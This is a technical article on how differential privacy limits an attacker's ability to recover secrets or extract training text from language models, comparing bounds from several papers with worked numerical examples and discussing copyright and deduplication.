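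The function 1 − f is concave (it bends downward), so the average of 1 − f(α_z) over the codes, weighted by the prior, is at most 1 − f evaluated at the same weighted average of α_z. The average α_z is at most κ, because a model trained without the record carries no information about which code was drawn, and the attacker can do no better with it than with the prior alone. Since 1 − f never decreases, this gives the ceiling of 1 − f(κ).

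For the guarantees in common use, the ceiling becomes:

- **Pure differential privacy:** the smaller of e^ε · κ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − κ).
- **With a positive delta:** the smaller of δ + e^ε · κ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − κ).
- **Gaussian differential privacy:** Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ).

These limits apply to an attacker's chance of success averaged over secrets. They don't protect someone whose code is 1234 from an attacker who always guesses 1234, because that guess is correct with or without the model. The limits also apply to an attacker who watched the training, but only if f covers the intermediate results, as it does in the standard analysis of DP-SGD.

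### How the bound developed

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, introduced the comparison with the best attack that ignores the model. Their attacker knows every training record except one and tries to produce something close enough to the missing one. For pure differential privacy they proved the ceiling e^ε · κ. For Gaussian noise they went through a related definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy, which summarizes the noise by a number ρ, and obtained

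exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²),

which holds when ρ is below ln(1/κ). For a Gaussian guarantee, ρ = μ²/2. With μ = 1 and a baseline of 10%, this gives a ceiling of 0.52, while the full trade-off curve gives 0.39.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, removed this slack by working directly with the distributions of the noisy gradients. They observed that their bound was one minus the trade-off function, and estimated the bound by simulation. Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, then derived bounds that don't require simulation. Che and colleagues report that Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues showed in 2025 that the same expression also covers re-identification and the inference of single attributes.

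In August 2026, Che and colleagues extended the bound to lists of guesses and adaptive prompting. They also proved that for every baseline of the form m/N, some algorithm with trade-off curve f reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can lower it without knowing more about the algorithm than its trade-off curve.

Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) caution in *ATTAXONOMY* that an upper bound on the probability of reconstruction may mean little by itself, because it depends heavily on the data and on what counts as success. A bound of 50% would be alarming for a credit card number but not for a coin toss, which anyone can guess half the time.

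### A random number and a popular one

If the secret is nine random digits and the attacker gets one guess, κ = 10⁻⁹. Pure differential privacy then limits the attacker's chance of guessing the secret to at most 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ at epsilon = 2 and 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 45,000, at epsilon = 10. The chance of recovery is therefore still small at epsilon = 10, even though that value gives practically no protection against the worst-case membership test.

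Delta can greatly increase these figures. With epsilon = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the ceiling is 1.0007 × 10⁻⁵, over a thousand times the value for pure differential privacy. No lower ceiling follows from the pair alone, because it allows a catastrophic failure with probability δ. A Gaussian guarantee that passes through the same pair has μ ≈ 0.5 and a ceiling of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸.

At epsilon = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, by contrast, μ is about 2 and the Gaussian ceiling is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the ceiling from the (epsilon, δ) pair. The two match because the pair's bound happens to touch the Gaussian curve at a false-positive rate of almost exactly one in a billion, the baseline here.

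For the code that 30% of people choose, e^ε · κ is 2.2 at epsilon = 2. This is above 1, so it doesn't limit the attacker's chance of success, but the other expression limits it to 1 − 0.135 · 0.7 = 0.91. The Gaussian guarantee with μ ≈ 0.5 lowers that limit to 0.49. The attacker guesses this code 30% of the time without the model, so part of any such success doesn't require a leak.

The same calculation accounts for the lower rows of the Penn Treebank table. At epsilon = 5.26, an attacker with one guess has at most a 1.9 in 10 million chance of naming the canary's digits. One can bound exposure too. A random number has exposure of at least x when it falls in the top 2⁻ˣ of the model's ranking, and an attacker allowed that many guesses would then find it. So

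Pr[exposure ≥ x] ≤ e^ε · 2⁻ˣ + δ.

At epsilon = 1.21, an exposure of 10 or more has a probability of at most 0.33%.

For a nine-digit number and one guess, the limit e^ε · κ reaches 1 at epsilon = ln 10⁹ ≈ 20.7, so it cannot explain the low exposures at epsilon = 89 and above. A full Gaussian curve would not explain them either, because the curve that passes through epsilon = 89 and δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ ≈ 8.7, which puts the upper limit on the chance of recovery above 99%.

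Carlini and colleagues offered two explanations for their result. First, a small amount of clipping and noise seemed to weaken the influence of a single unusual sentence far more than the theory guaranteed. Second, the computed epsilon was only an upper bound, which better proofs had since lowered for some procedures. Their attack also used only the finished model's output probabilities.

Hayes and colleagues found that this restriction matters when they reconstructed training images. An attack on the final model failed at every reasonable privacy setting. An attack that used all the intermediate noisy gradients began to work somewhere between epsilon = 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on small colour photographs. Using an epsilon of 89 to protect a nine-digit number means relying on the limits of today's attacks.

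### How unpredictable a secret must be

Often the whole prior is unknown, but one can estimate the probability of its most likely value. Min-entropy, written H∞, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A random four-digit code has a min-entropy of 13.3 bits. The code from the staff example has 1.7 bits, no matter how varied the other 70% of choices are.

A single guess succeeds with probability at most 2^(−H∞), so κ is at most m · 2^(−H∞). To keep recovery at or below a tolerated probability τ under pure differential privacy, it is enough that e^ε · m · 2^(−H∞) ≤ τ. Taking logarithms gives the rule that Che and colleagues propose:

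H∞ ≥ H* = ε · log₂ e + log₂(m/τ).

The required entropy H* rises by 1.44 bits for each unit of epsilon, and by one bit when the number of guesses doubles or the tolerated risk τ halves. For τ = 1% and one guess, H* is 9.5 bits at epsilon = 2 and 21.1 bits at epsilon = 10. A random four-digit code has 13.3 bits, so it meets the requirement at epsilon = 2, even against 13 guesses, but not at epsilon = 10, even against one. A random nine-digit number has 29.9 bits and meets the requirement at epsilon = 10 against up to 454 guesses.

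Che and colleagues checked the rule on a simple algorithm that releases noisy counts with epsilon = 1. Against an attacker with four guesses, the success rate crossed 10% at about 6.8 bits, as predicted.

The rule assumes delta is zero. With a positive delta, the condition becomes e^ε · κ ≤ τ − δ, so the general ceiling cannot fall below delta, however high the entropy.

For uneven priors, the rule is safe but can be stricter than necessary, because it treats all m guesses as if they were as good as the best one. In one experiment by Che and colleagues, the prior had a min-entropy of 2.5 bits and the attacker had four guesses. The entropy formula gives a baseline of up to 0.71, but the four most likely values had a combined probability of only 0.355. With this true baseline, the ceiling on the attacker's success rate at epsilon = 1 is 0.76. The attack succeeded 41% of the time, which is compatible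 with the guarantee.

H* is also too strict when the tolerated risk τ is above e^ε/(e^ε + 1). At epsilon = 1 and τ = 0.9, it requires 1.595 bits. A secret with three equally likely values has only 1.585 bits, but the ceiling on the chance of recovering it is 0.75, which is below the tolerated 0.9.

In practice, the harder problem is finding the min-entropy. Using the improbability of the secret itself, under a model that wasn't trained on it, can badly overestimate the min-entropy, because an unusual secret may sit in a place where most people would have written something obvious. Che and colleagues planted strings sampled from a language model and compared the two measures. In one set of 240 strings, 140 looked unpredictable enough by their own improbability, although their min-entropy was below the threshold. The relevant min-entropy is also what remains after the attacker has taken the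 rest of the training data into account, so it may be close to zero if another document paraphrases the secret.

### Many secrets at once

An attacker with a model trained on a company's email would probably try to recover more than one code. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of secrets an attacker recovers from n targets, where each target has its own prior and a near miss may count as a success.

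Their theorem for pure differential privacy starts from the attacker's actual guesses. For target i, let p_i be the probability that a fresh draw from that target's prior would make those guesses a success. Define

β_i = e^ε · p_i / (1 − p_i + e^ε · p_i).

Whatever model the training produced, the attacker's chance of at least v successes is no greater than the chance of at least v heads in n independent coin tosses, where toss i lands heads with probability β_i.

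The formula for β_i is the posterior-odds bound from membership inference, applied to whether the guess is right instead of whether the record was present. Replacing a secret that fits the guess with one that doesn't changes only one record in the dataset. Under a replace-one guarantee, observing the model can therefore multiply the prior odds that the guess is right, p_i/(1 − p_i), by at most e^ε.

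The proof extends the limit from one target to n by taking the targets in order, fixing the secrets of the earlier ones and applying the same limit to the next. The targets must be independent, because otherwise the earlier secrets would change the next target's prior. If a company issues its codes in sequence, one recovered code reveals all the others, and independent coin flips no longer model the number of successes. Swanberg and colleagues regard independence as a requirement of differential privacy itself, because when records are correlated, one person's data can have more influence than the guarantee accounts for.

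The theorem also requires the attacker's score to be a sum over targets, with 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. A success can be an exact match, a guess within some distance of the truth, or at least one successful guess out of several. The theorem does not cover a score that gives credit only for recovering both halves of a key shared between two targets. Records outside the target group can be anything, and the attacker may know or even choose all of them.

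Suppose 100 employees have random four-digit codes, the attacker makes one guess for each, and epsilon is 2 under replace-one. Each β_i is about 0.00074, so the chance of recovering even one code is at most 7.1%, compared with 1% by blind guessing. If a code counts as recovered when at least three of its four digits are right, p_i rises from 0.0001 to 0.0037 and β_i rises to 0.027, so the attacker can expect to recover at most 2.7 codes.

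If each of the 100 codes can instead be guessed 30% of the time, β_i is 0.76. The expected number of successes is then at most 76, and the chance of 84 or more is below 5%. If some codes are easier to guess than others, each employee has a separate β_i.

Earlier bounds, including that of Balle and colleagues, are based on the prior probability of the best possible guess, so a suspicious success can look unremarkable under them. Suppose 30% of people choose the password 1234, and an attacker looks at the model and names a password that only one person in a million would choose. The earlier bounds limit the average success rate, and that limit is already high because of 1234, so a correct guess here would not look unusual. The theorem of Swanberg and colleagues uses the prior probability of the password the attacker names. At epsilon = 2, the guess has at most a 7.4 in a million chance of being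 right.

When δ is positive, no limit can hold for every individual model, for the same reason that the bound on certainty in membership inference fails. Swanberg and colleagues instead average over training runs and add at most nδ to the probability of v or more successes. For n = 100 targets and δ = 10⁻⁵, that adds at most 0.1%. If the trade-off curve is known, one can use the (ε, δ) pair on it that gives the lowest bound. For a single target with a baseline of 10% and a replace-one guarantee of μ = 1, the lowest bound is about 0.33, compared with 0.39 from 1 − f(κ).

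When a secret is easy to guess without the model, the bound on an attack's success rate can be high even at a small epsilon. Swanberg and colleagues sampled 100 records from a statistical model of a US census survey and released noisy counts from them at epsilon = 1. Guessing each person's sex from the prior was right 56% of the time, and their attack was right 65%. The bound, at 95% confidence, was 84 correct answers out of 100. They also tested the bound against attacks on a fine-tuned GPT-2.

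### Why the ceiling is 0.76 in one case and 0.91 in the other

For a secret with a 30% baseline and epsilon = 2, this theorem gives a ceiling of 0.76 under a replace-one guarantee, whereas 1 − f(κ) gave 0.91 under an add/remove guarantee.

To recover a secret code, an attacker must distinguish between versions of the same record that contain different codes, such as 1234 and 4417. Replace-one adjacency limits the likelihood ratio between two versions to e^ε, but add/remove adjacency limits it only to e^(2ε).

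An example adapted from Che and colleagues reaches the higher ceiling. A secret has ten equally likely values and the attacker has three guesses, so κ = 0.3. If the record is absent, the algorithm publishes three of the ten values at random. If the record is present, with probability 0.865 it publishes a random set of three that includes the secret, and otherwise it publishes any three at random. The attacker guesses the three published values and succeeds with probability 0.865 + 0.135 · 0.3 = 0.905.

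Adding the record makes each set that contains the secret 3.02 times as likely and each set without it 0.135 times as likely. Both factors lie between e⁻² and e², so the algorithm has an add/remove epsilon of 2. But replacing one secret with another can change the probability of a set by a factor of 3.02/0.135 = 22.3, which is e^3.1. The algorithm's replace-one epsilon is therefore 3.1, and putting 3.1 into the formula for β_i gives 0.905 again.

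The two formulas give nearly the same result for secrets that are hard to guess. For nine random digits, both give 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ at epsilon = 2. Using the formula that matches the reported guarantee is better than converting the guarantee first. Converting an add/remove epsilon of 2 into a replace-one epsilon of 4 would raise the upper bound for the 30% secret from 0.91 to 0.96.

### Equal epsilons, unequal protection

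Two training runs with the same epsilon, delta and neighbour relation can differ in how well they protect a secret. Hayes and colleagues showed this with an attacker who has every noisy gradient from training and all the records except one. The attacker also has a list of ten equally likely candidates for the missing record, so κ = 0.1.

They chose a shortlist because an attacker seldom cares about every pixel of a photograph. In a photograph of a car with a four-digit licence plate, the useful secret is which of 10,000 numbers is on the plate. The length of the shortlist also sets the difficulty, which ranges from choosing between two candidates, a task close to membership inference, to full reconstruction.

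Their attack subtracts the gradients of the known records from each noisy gradient. It then computes the clipped gradient that each candidate would have produced and scores the candidate by the inner product of that gradient with the remainder. The attacker adds up each candidate's scores over all steps and picks the candidate with the highest total. The remainder contains the true candidate's gradient plus noise, so the true candidate tends to score highest. When each step uses only a random batch, the missing record takes part in only some of the steps, so an improved version adds up only the highest scores.

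On an image classifier trained with full batches, the attack's success rate came close to the theoretical upper bound at epsilon = 1, 10 and 100. The older bound of Balle and colleagues was already useless at epsilon = 10. When the attacker had more candidates to choose from, both the upper bound and the success rate fell, and they stayed fairly close for epsilon below 10 and up to about 1,000 candidates.

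Hayes and colleagues then fixed epsilon at 4, delta at 10⁻⁵ and the number of steps at 100. They varied the sampling fraction q and adjusted the noise each time to keep the guarantee the same.

| sampling fraction | ceiling on recovery | measured attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.20 | about 0.15 |
| 0.99 | about 0.35 | about 0.32 |

Both rows have the same published (ε, δ) pair, which on its own would allow a success rate of 98%. The two trade-off curves agree at that pair but differ at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is the point to use for a baseline of 0.1.

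How often the missing record is sampled may explain this. At a sampling fraction of 0.01, the record is used in one of the 100 steps on average, and in 37% of runs it is never used. In those runs the attacker learns nothing about it and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing it. The rare runs that draw the record several times leak the most, and at such a small delta they largely determine epsilon. At 0.99, the record is in nearly every batch, so almost every run leaks a moderate amount.

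Hayes and colleagues found that raising the number of steps or the sampling fraction at a fixed epsilon tends to raise the upper bound on the chance of recovering a secret. A developer worried about a particular kind of secret can therefore compare training settings by this bound as well as by epsilon. Computing the bound requires the noise level, sampling fraction and number of steps.

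## Why a private model can still emit training text

The limit on how likely a secret is to be recovered depends on the baseline. Discoverable extraction, the usual test for language models, has no baseline. It counts every correct continuation of a training text as a success, whether the model memorized the text or the text is so predictable that any competent model would have continued it the same way. Differential privacy limits only the successes that come from memorization.

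### What extraction tests count

In the standard version of discoverable extraction, a tester splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, and prompts the model with the prefix. The model generates greedily, taking the most likely token at every step. The text counts as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly. Greedy generation always returns the same output for a given prefix, so the test gives a yes-or-no result for each text.

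Most users instead receive text sampled at random from the model's probabilities, and they can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that the greedy test misses. The open model Pythia 12B was prompted with the opening of a training text. Greedy generation reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so the output diverged there and never returned to the text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step produces the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%.

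One pass of the model over the true text is enough to calculate that figure. The pass gives the probability of each suffix token after the true tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is p_z, the chance that a single query returns the suffix. The chance of at least one success in n independent queries is

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ.

Hayes and colleagues call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p over n queries. For the Pythia example, the chance is slightly better than even with four queries and 97% with twenty.

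The greedy test can understate or overstate how much training text an attacker can extract. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron emails in Pythia's training data from the model with 2.8 billion parameters. Sampling from the top 40 tokens with unlimited queries raises the rate to 9.04%. The rate can't go higher because this sampling gives every other token a probability of zero. But if success must be almost certain (p = 0.999), an attacker who samples needs more than 169 queries per email to match the greedy rate. The choice of test can even change which model looks safer, since Pythia 1B leaks more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under the greedy test but less under the probabilistic one.

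Counting only exact matches also misses leaks, since a copy with one changed comma reveals just as much. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a small edit distance of the suffix, usually counted in inserted, deleted or substituted tokens. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B returns the exact continuation 14.3% of the time. Two near copies have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, which brings the total to at least 35.8%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has over a trillion variants with at most two substitutions, so the method searches only for the most likely continuations and reports a lower bound. On Wikipedia text, the share of sequences that OLMo 2 32B emits with a probability of at least 0.1%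 rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when near copies were included.

An attacker without the training data doesn't have the original prefix, but can prompt the model with snippets from the internet or with odd inputs, such as one word repeated many times, and then try to establish whether the output came from the training data. Researchers call text obtained this way extractable, as opposed to discoverable. A tester who has the prefix can still miss text by using it in only one form. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) varied the length and wording of prompts to Pythia and combined the results. Small changes to the prompt recovered over 20% more text, because some passages appeared only after a shorter prompt. Combining several checkpoints or model sizes increased the amount recovered by up to half.

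A DP-SGD guarantee covers all these prompts and, under the standard analysis, the checkpoints of a run. Models of different sizes are trained in separate runs on the same data, so their privacy losses add up.

### The limit for one fixed string

Choose a prompt, a sampling method and a target string before training. Let P_in be the probability that training a model on data that include a certain record, then prompting it once, yields the target string. Let P_out be the same probability when the data lack the record. The prompt and the target are the same in both cases, even if someone copied them from the record. Whether the string appears then depends on the training data only through the model. By post-processing,

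P_in ≤ e^ε · P_out + δ.

The mirror bound from membership inference also applies, with P_in as the true-positive rate and P_out as the false-positive rate. With the full trade-off curve f, P_in is at most 1 − f(P_out). This bound holds for each string separately, unlike the similar bound on secret recovery, which is an average over possible secrets. For near-verbatim extraction, P_in and P_out refer to the whole set of acceptable variants instead of a single string.

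Suppose Alice's email ends with the footer "This message is confidential and intended only for the addressee". Thousands of other emails have the same footer, so a model trained without hers, given the first four words, completes it 90% of the time. At epsilon = 2 the direct bound is above 1, so it sets no limit, and the mirror bound allows a probability of 98.6% when her email is included. Reducing epsilon to zero would leave the probability at 90%. A tester who picked Alice's email would nearly always record an extraction.

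The guarantee also prevents her email from making the footer rare. At epsilon = 2, the inequality limits the probability that the model does *not* produce the footer to at most 7.39 · 0.1, or 74%. The model must therefore still produce the footer at least 26% of the time.

Now suppose the email contains a random key of 32 hexadecimal characters. There are 2¹²⁸ such keys, and a model trained without the email has no information about which one the email contains. Averaged over the possible keys, P_out is at most 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹. At epsilon = 2 the ceiling is 2.2 × 10⁻³⁸ plus delta, so delta accounts for almost all of it.

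### One released model and many queries

P_in averages over both training runs and the randomness of sampling. A value of 0.1% can mean that every run produces a model that emits the string once in a thousand queries, or that one run in a thousand produces a model that emits it every time. People outside the company get only one model and want to know which case applies to it.

The guarantee can only limit how often training produces a bad model. Call a model bad if it emits the string with a probability of at least t. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a bad model is at most the average emission probability divided by t, which gives

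Pr[bad model] ≤ (e^ε · P_out + δ)/t.

A better bound comes from applying Markov's inequality to the models trained without the record, and only then using the privacy guarantee on the set of bad models:

Pr[bad model] ≤ e^ε · P_out/t + δ.

The order matters because only the first bound divides δ by t. With ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁵, P_out = 10⁻⁹ and t = 0.001, the first bound is 1% and the second is 0.0017%. If a million training strings each satisfy these conditions, the expected number that the released model emits with probability 0.1% or more is at most about 17.

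Repeated queries increase the chance of seeing the string at least once, whether or not the model was trained on the record. If every model trained without the record emits a phrase with probability 0.1% per query, a thousand queries produce it at least once 63% of the time. At epsilon = 2, the upper bound on that chance for a model trained with the record rises from 0.74% for one query to 95% for a thousand. For the random key, a million queries raise the bound only to 2.2 × 10⁻³², plus the same delta as before.

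In the formula 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ, p_z must be the probability that a particular model emits the string. Using the average over training runs instead can make the result too high. If one model in a thousand always emits the string and the rest never do, a thousand queries to the released model are no more likely to extract it than a single query.

### The argument that privacy and extraction are separate

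Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that hiding whether a record was in the training data is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing extraction. They point out that success at membership inference and reconstruction is measured relative to what an attacker could do beforehand, whereas success at extraction is measured by the absolute probability that the model emits the text.

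Their proof compares two upper limits for pure differential privacy. One is the ceiling on the advantage of a membership test, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The other is a ceiling on extraction for a text with baseline p₀:

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀).

This is the formula for β_i from the previous section in a different arrangement. The extraction ceiling is the higher of the two whenever

p₀ > (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1).

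At epsilon = 2 the crossover is at a baseline of 30%, and it approaches one third as epsilon grows. Liu, Evans and Xiong conclude that protection against membership inference doesn't imply protection against extraction at baselines above the crossover, and that the reverse implication fails at baselines below it.

Comparing upper bounds is a weak way to prove this, because no algorithm has to reach either bound. Two examples show it more directly. A model trained only on other people's emails has epsilon = 0 with respect to Alice's, yet it can still reproduce her footer. An algorithm that publishes only the sentence "Alice's email was in the data" reveals her membership with certainty but none of the email's text.

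Liu, Evans and Xiong propose replacing epsilon with a measure based on the number of queries an attack needs. A model's interface is (l, b)-inextractable with respect to a set of protected texts if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any string of l tokens from them. Here b = −log₂ p*, where p* is the highest probability that a single query produces such a string.

Their estimate of p* assumes that the attacker can adjust the sampling separately for each token. Suppose the correct token ranks r-th in the model's list. The attacker restricts sampling to the top r tokens and raises the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, until all r are about equally likely. The correct token then comes up with a probability of almost 1/r, the highest value these settings can achieve. For the whole string, the estimate is the product

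1/r₁ · 1/r₂ · … · 1/r_l.

In the Pythia example, every correct token ranks first except one that ranks second. The product is 1/2, so b = 1 and the attacker needs two queries on average, compared with about six under the fixed sampling settings Hayes and colleagues used.

The measure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the attacker knows the ranks, which a real attacker could know only by already having the text. It also depends only on the most extractable string, so if greedy generation reproduces even one protected string, b is zero for the whole set. Unlike epsilon, the measure describes a particular released model, and it doesn't show whether the model learned a string from a protected document or would have produced it anyway.

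Liu, Evans and Xiong also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails with differential privacy. Private training reduced the number of extractable strings, but lowering epsilon did not reduce it by several orders of magnitude. A smaller epsilon helped especially little for strings of only 10 tokens. They connect this result to the first half of their theorem.

The connection is plausible, because many 10-token pieces of an email are greetings, date lines or parts of footers. GPT-2 could have learned these from the other emails or before fine-tuning, when the guarantee did not apply. Liu, Evans and Xiong found that emails used for fine-tuning and held-out emails generally differed little in extractability, and that some held-out strings were also easy to extract. Measuring how much of the remaining extraction under differential privacy was leakage would require the extraction rate for the same strings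 from models fine-tuned without them.

In another of their experiments, they combined instruction tuning with ParaPO, a further training stage that discourages verbatim reproduction, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on passages from books. The share of strings extractable at b = 32 fell from 20% to 0.4%. This kind of training can suppress a passage no matter how many training documents contained it, but there is no proof that other prompts won't bring the passage back.

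### The reply: such texts must have a high baseline

Che and colleagues accept the separation but show where the examples of "private yet extractable" must lie. Their argument turns the ceiling on secret recovery around. Under pure differential privacy, if an attack recovers a secret with a probability above τ, and τ is at most one half, then the baseline must be above

e^(−ε) · τ.

At epsilon = 2, an attack can succeed more than half the time only if the attacker could have guessed the secret at least 6.8% of the time without the model. Similarly, by the fixed-string inequality, a model trained with the record can emit a given string more than half the time only if models trained without the record emit that string at least 6.8% of the time.

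What counts as "high" depends on epsilon, however. At epsilon = 8, the threshold for the same success rate falls to about 1 in 6,000. Two guesses at a random four-digit code have a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, which is above that threshold, even though such a code is not boilerplate. The reply is therefore much less reassuring at large epsilons than at small ones.

The two sides also define extraction differently. Liu, Evans and Xiong count the queries needed to make the model emit a protected string in any context. Che and colleagues allow unlimited queries but limit the attacker's final list of guesses, and they fix the text around the secret. Their reply covers the other side's examples only if those can be restated in these terms, and it addresses only the claim that differential privacy is insufficient. Neither side disputes that a model can reveal membership even when its training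 data is hard to extract.

### Text the model was never trained on

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) investigated how often ordinary text has a high baseline. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document, and found 151,598 cases in which it completed the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

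The new model still completed about 40% of them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues examined randomly chosen sequences and found near-duplicates of each in the remaining data. They then used a stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. About 1% of the completions remained, and these were increasingly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the experiment's design with OLMo-2-1B and found that licences and other boilerplate were common among the sequences that the model could complete.

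All 151,598 sequences would count as successes on the original extraction test, but a model could complete about 40% of them without exact copies in its training data. This share doesn't apply to training text in general, because the experiment included only sequences that the first model had already completed. It also doesn't measure P_out for a single record. Deleting one record would usually leave the near-duplicates and any other exact copies in place, so a model might still complete a larger share.

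Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues distinguish completing a text from extracting it, which also requires proof that the text was in the training data. Even with that proof, the model might have produced the text without training on that particular copy.

Hayes and colleagues tried to rule out lucky completions by comparing Enron emails with emails from a spam collection that Pythia had not trained on. With the threshold p at 0.1, Pythia 2.8B generated almost none of the unseen emails within 50,000 queries each, and fewer than 1% with far more. For the training emails, the rate exceeded 5%. This is good evidence that chance alone doesn't explain the extractions. But the two collections differ in style and content, so the comparison doesn't measure how well a model would complete Enron's standard phrases without having seen a given email.

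### Counterfactual memorization

Counterfactual memorization measures how much training on a text improves a model's performance on that text. Each model gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it does on the text, such as 1 for an exact completion and 0 for anything else. The measure is the average score of models trained with the text minus the average score of models trained with another randomly drawn text in its place.

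Che and colleagues show that under a pure replace-one guarantee this difference is at most

tanh(ε/2) = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

which is also the ceiling on the advantage in membership inference. The two ceilings agree because one can turn any such score into a membership test by answering "member" with a probability equal to the score. The average score with the text is then the test's true-positive rate, and the average without it is the false-positive rate. They also agree when delta is positive and for Gaussian guarantees.

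At epsilon = 2 the ceiling is 0.76, or 0.96 if that epsilon is defined for adding or removing a record. The ceiling also applies only to scores with a fixed range. Log-loss, the usual measure of prediction error, has no upper limit, so no finite ceiling holds for it.

The highest possible increase for a particular string depends on its baseline. With a replace-one epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, the limits are:

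| emission probability without the text | highest probability with it | largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.001 | 0.0074 | 0.0064 |
| 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 0.5 | 0.932 | 0.432 |
| 0.9 | 0.986 | 0.086 |

The increase can reach its ceiling of 0.76 only for strings that a model would emit about 12% of the time anyway. It must be tiny for a random key, because the total probability of emitting the key is tiny, and small for a standard footer, because the model would emit the footer almost every time anyway.

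Measuring counterfactual memorization properly requires many training runs with and without the text, which is impractical for large models. Liu, Evans and Xiong instead compare Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-2, which stands in for a model that never saw the text. Llama is much larger and trained on more data, so part of any difference arises because it predicts text better in general. Che and colleagues prove that scores based on a model's loss on a text can also miss text that an attacker could recover.

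### Which risk matters

Liu, Evans and Xiong agree with Che and colleagues on the mathematics. They disagree mostly about whether to measure the second column of this table or the third. Epsilon gives the absolute probability that a model will output a text only if the baseline is known. To tell whether including Alice's email increased the risk to her, an extraction rate has to be compared with that of a model trained without the email. They still disagree about how useful the guarantee is when the baseline is unknown, as it usually is for natural text. On that question, Liu, Evans and Xiong have the stronger practical case, because a developer can measure emission directly but can seldom retrain the model without each text.

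For privacy, the increase is usually the more relevant quantity. If a model would complete the standard footer even without training on Alice's email, removing her email would not help her. But if the model emits her phone number after learning it from someone else's email, she still has a reason to care about the absolute probability, even though her own record adds little risk.

Copyright law also involves a comparison, but a different one. In the United States, a copyright holder must prove that the later work's maker had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar (Cohen, 2025, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*). The law allows independent creation, which seems to favour asking what the model would have produced without the work.

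Removing one copy of a work from the training data doesn't remove the model's access to it if other copies remain. Suppose 500 websites reproduce a chapter of a novel and a model trained on them recites it. The model would recite the chapter just as well if any one of those pages were removed, so each page adds almost nothing to the probability of reproduction. Cohen cites an objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that it is no defence to say one would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. The copyright holder has good reason to look at the absolute probability of reproduction, or to compare the model with one trained on no copy of the work.

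*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes *near access-freeness*, a condition that compares a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work. For every prompt, the model may be at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. The condition limits the outputs of a finished model, whereas differential privacy limits the training procedure, and developers can satisfy it without adding noise to training. However, it applies to each prompt separately. Cohen proves that a model can satisfy it and still let a user recover training data verbatim over a series of prompts, a few bits with each answer. A differential privacy guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of prompts grows.

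Under Cohen's own standard, a user who is unlikely to copy a work in a "clean room" should also be unlikely to copy it with the real model. In the clean room, the user has a model trained on data from which the developer has removed the work and everything derived from it. Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this standard, but only for data deduplicated so thoroughly that no two items derive from the same copyrighted work. He accepts that this is unrealistic for the huge datasets used in pretraining, though it may be feasible in some narrower settings.

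## Repeated text and the unit of protection

A guarantee for one unit gives little protection to text that appears in many units, because removing one unit leaves the other copies in the training data. To measure the protection of a phone number that appears in 50 emails, one has to compare training on all 50 with training on none.

### Group privacy

Start with a dataset D_0 in which no record contains the number. Add the records that do contain it one at a time, which gives D_1, D_2 and so on up to D_k. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the inequality from the definition applies to every step. Chaining the k steps gives

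Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_0) ∈ S] + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

Epsilon grows in proportion to k, and delta grows much faster. The sum in brackets equals (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With epsilon = 2 and five copies, the sum is 3,447, so a delta of 10⁻⁵ becomes 3.4%. At seven copies, delta exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer limits anything.

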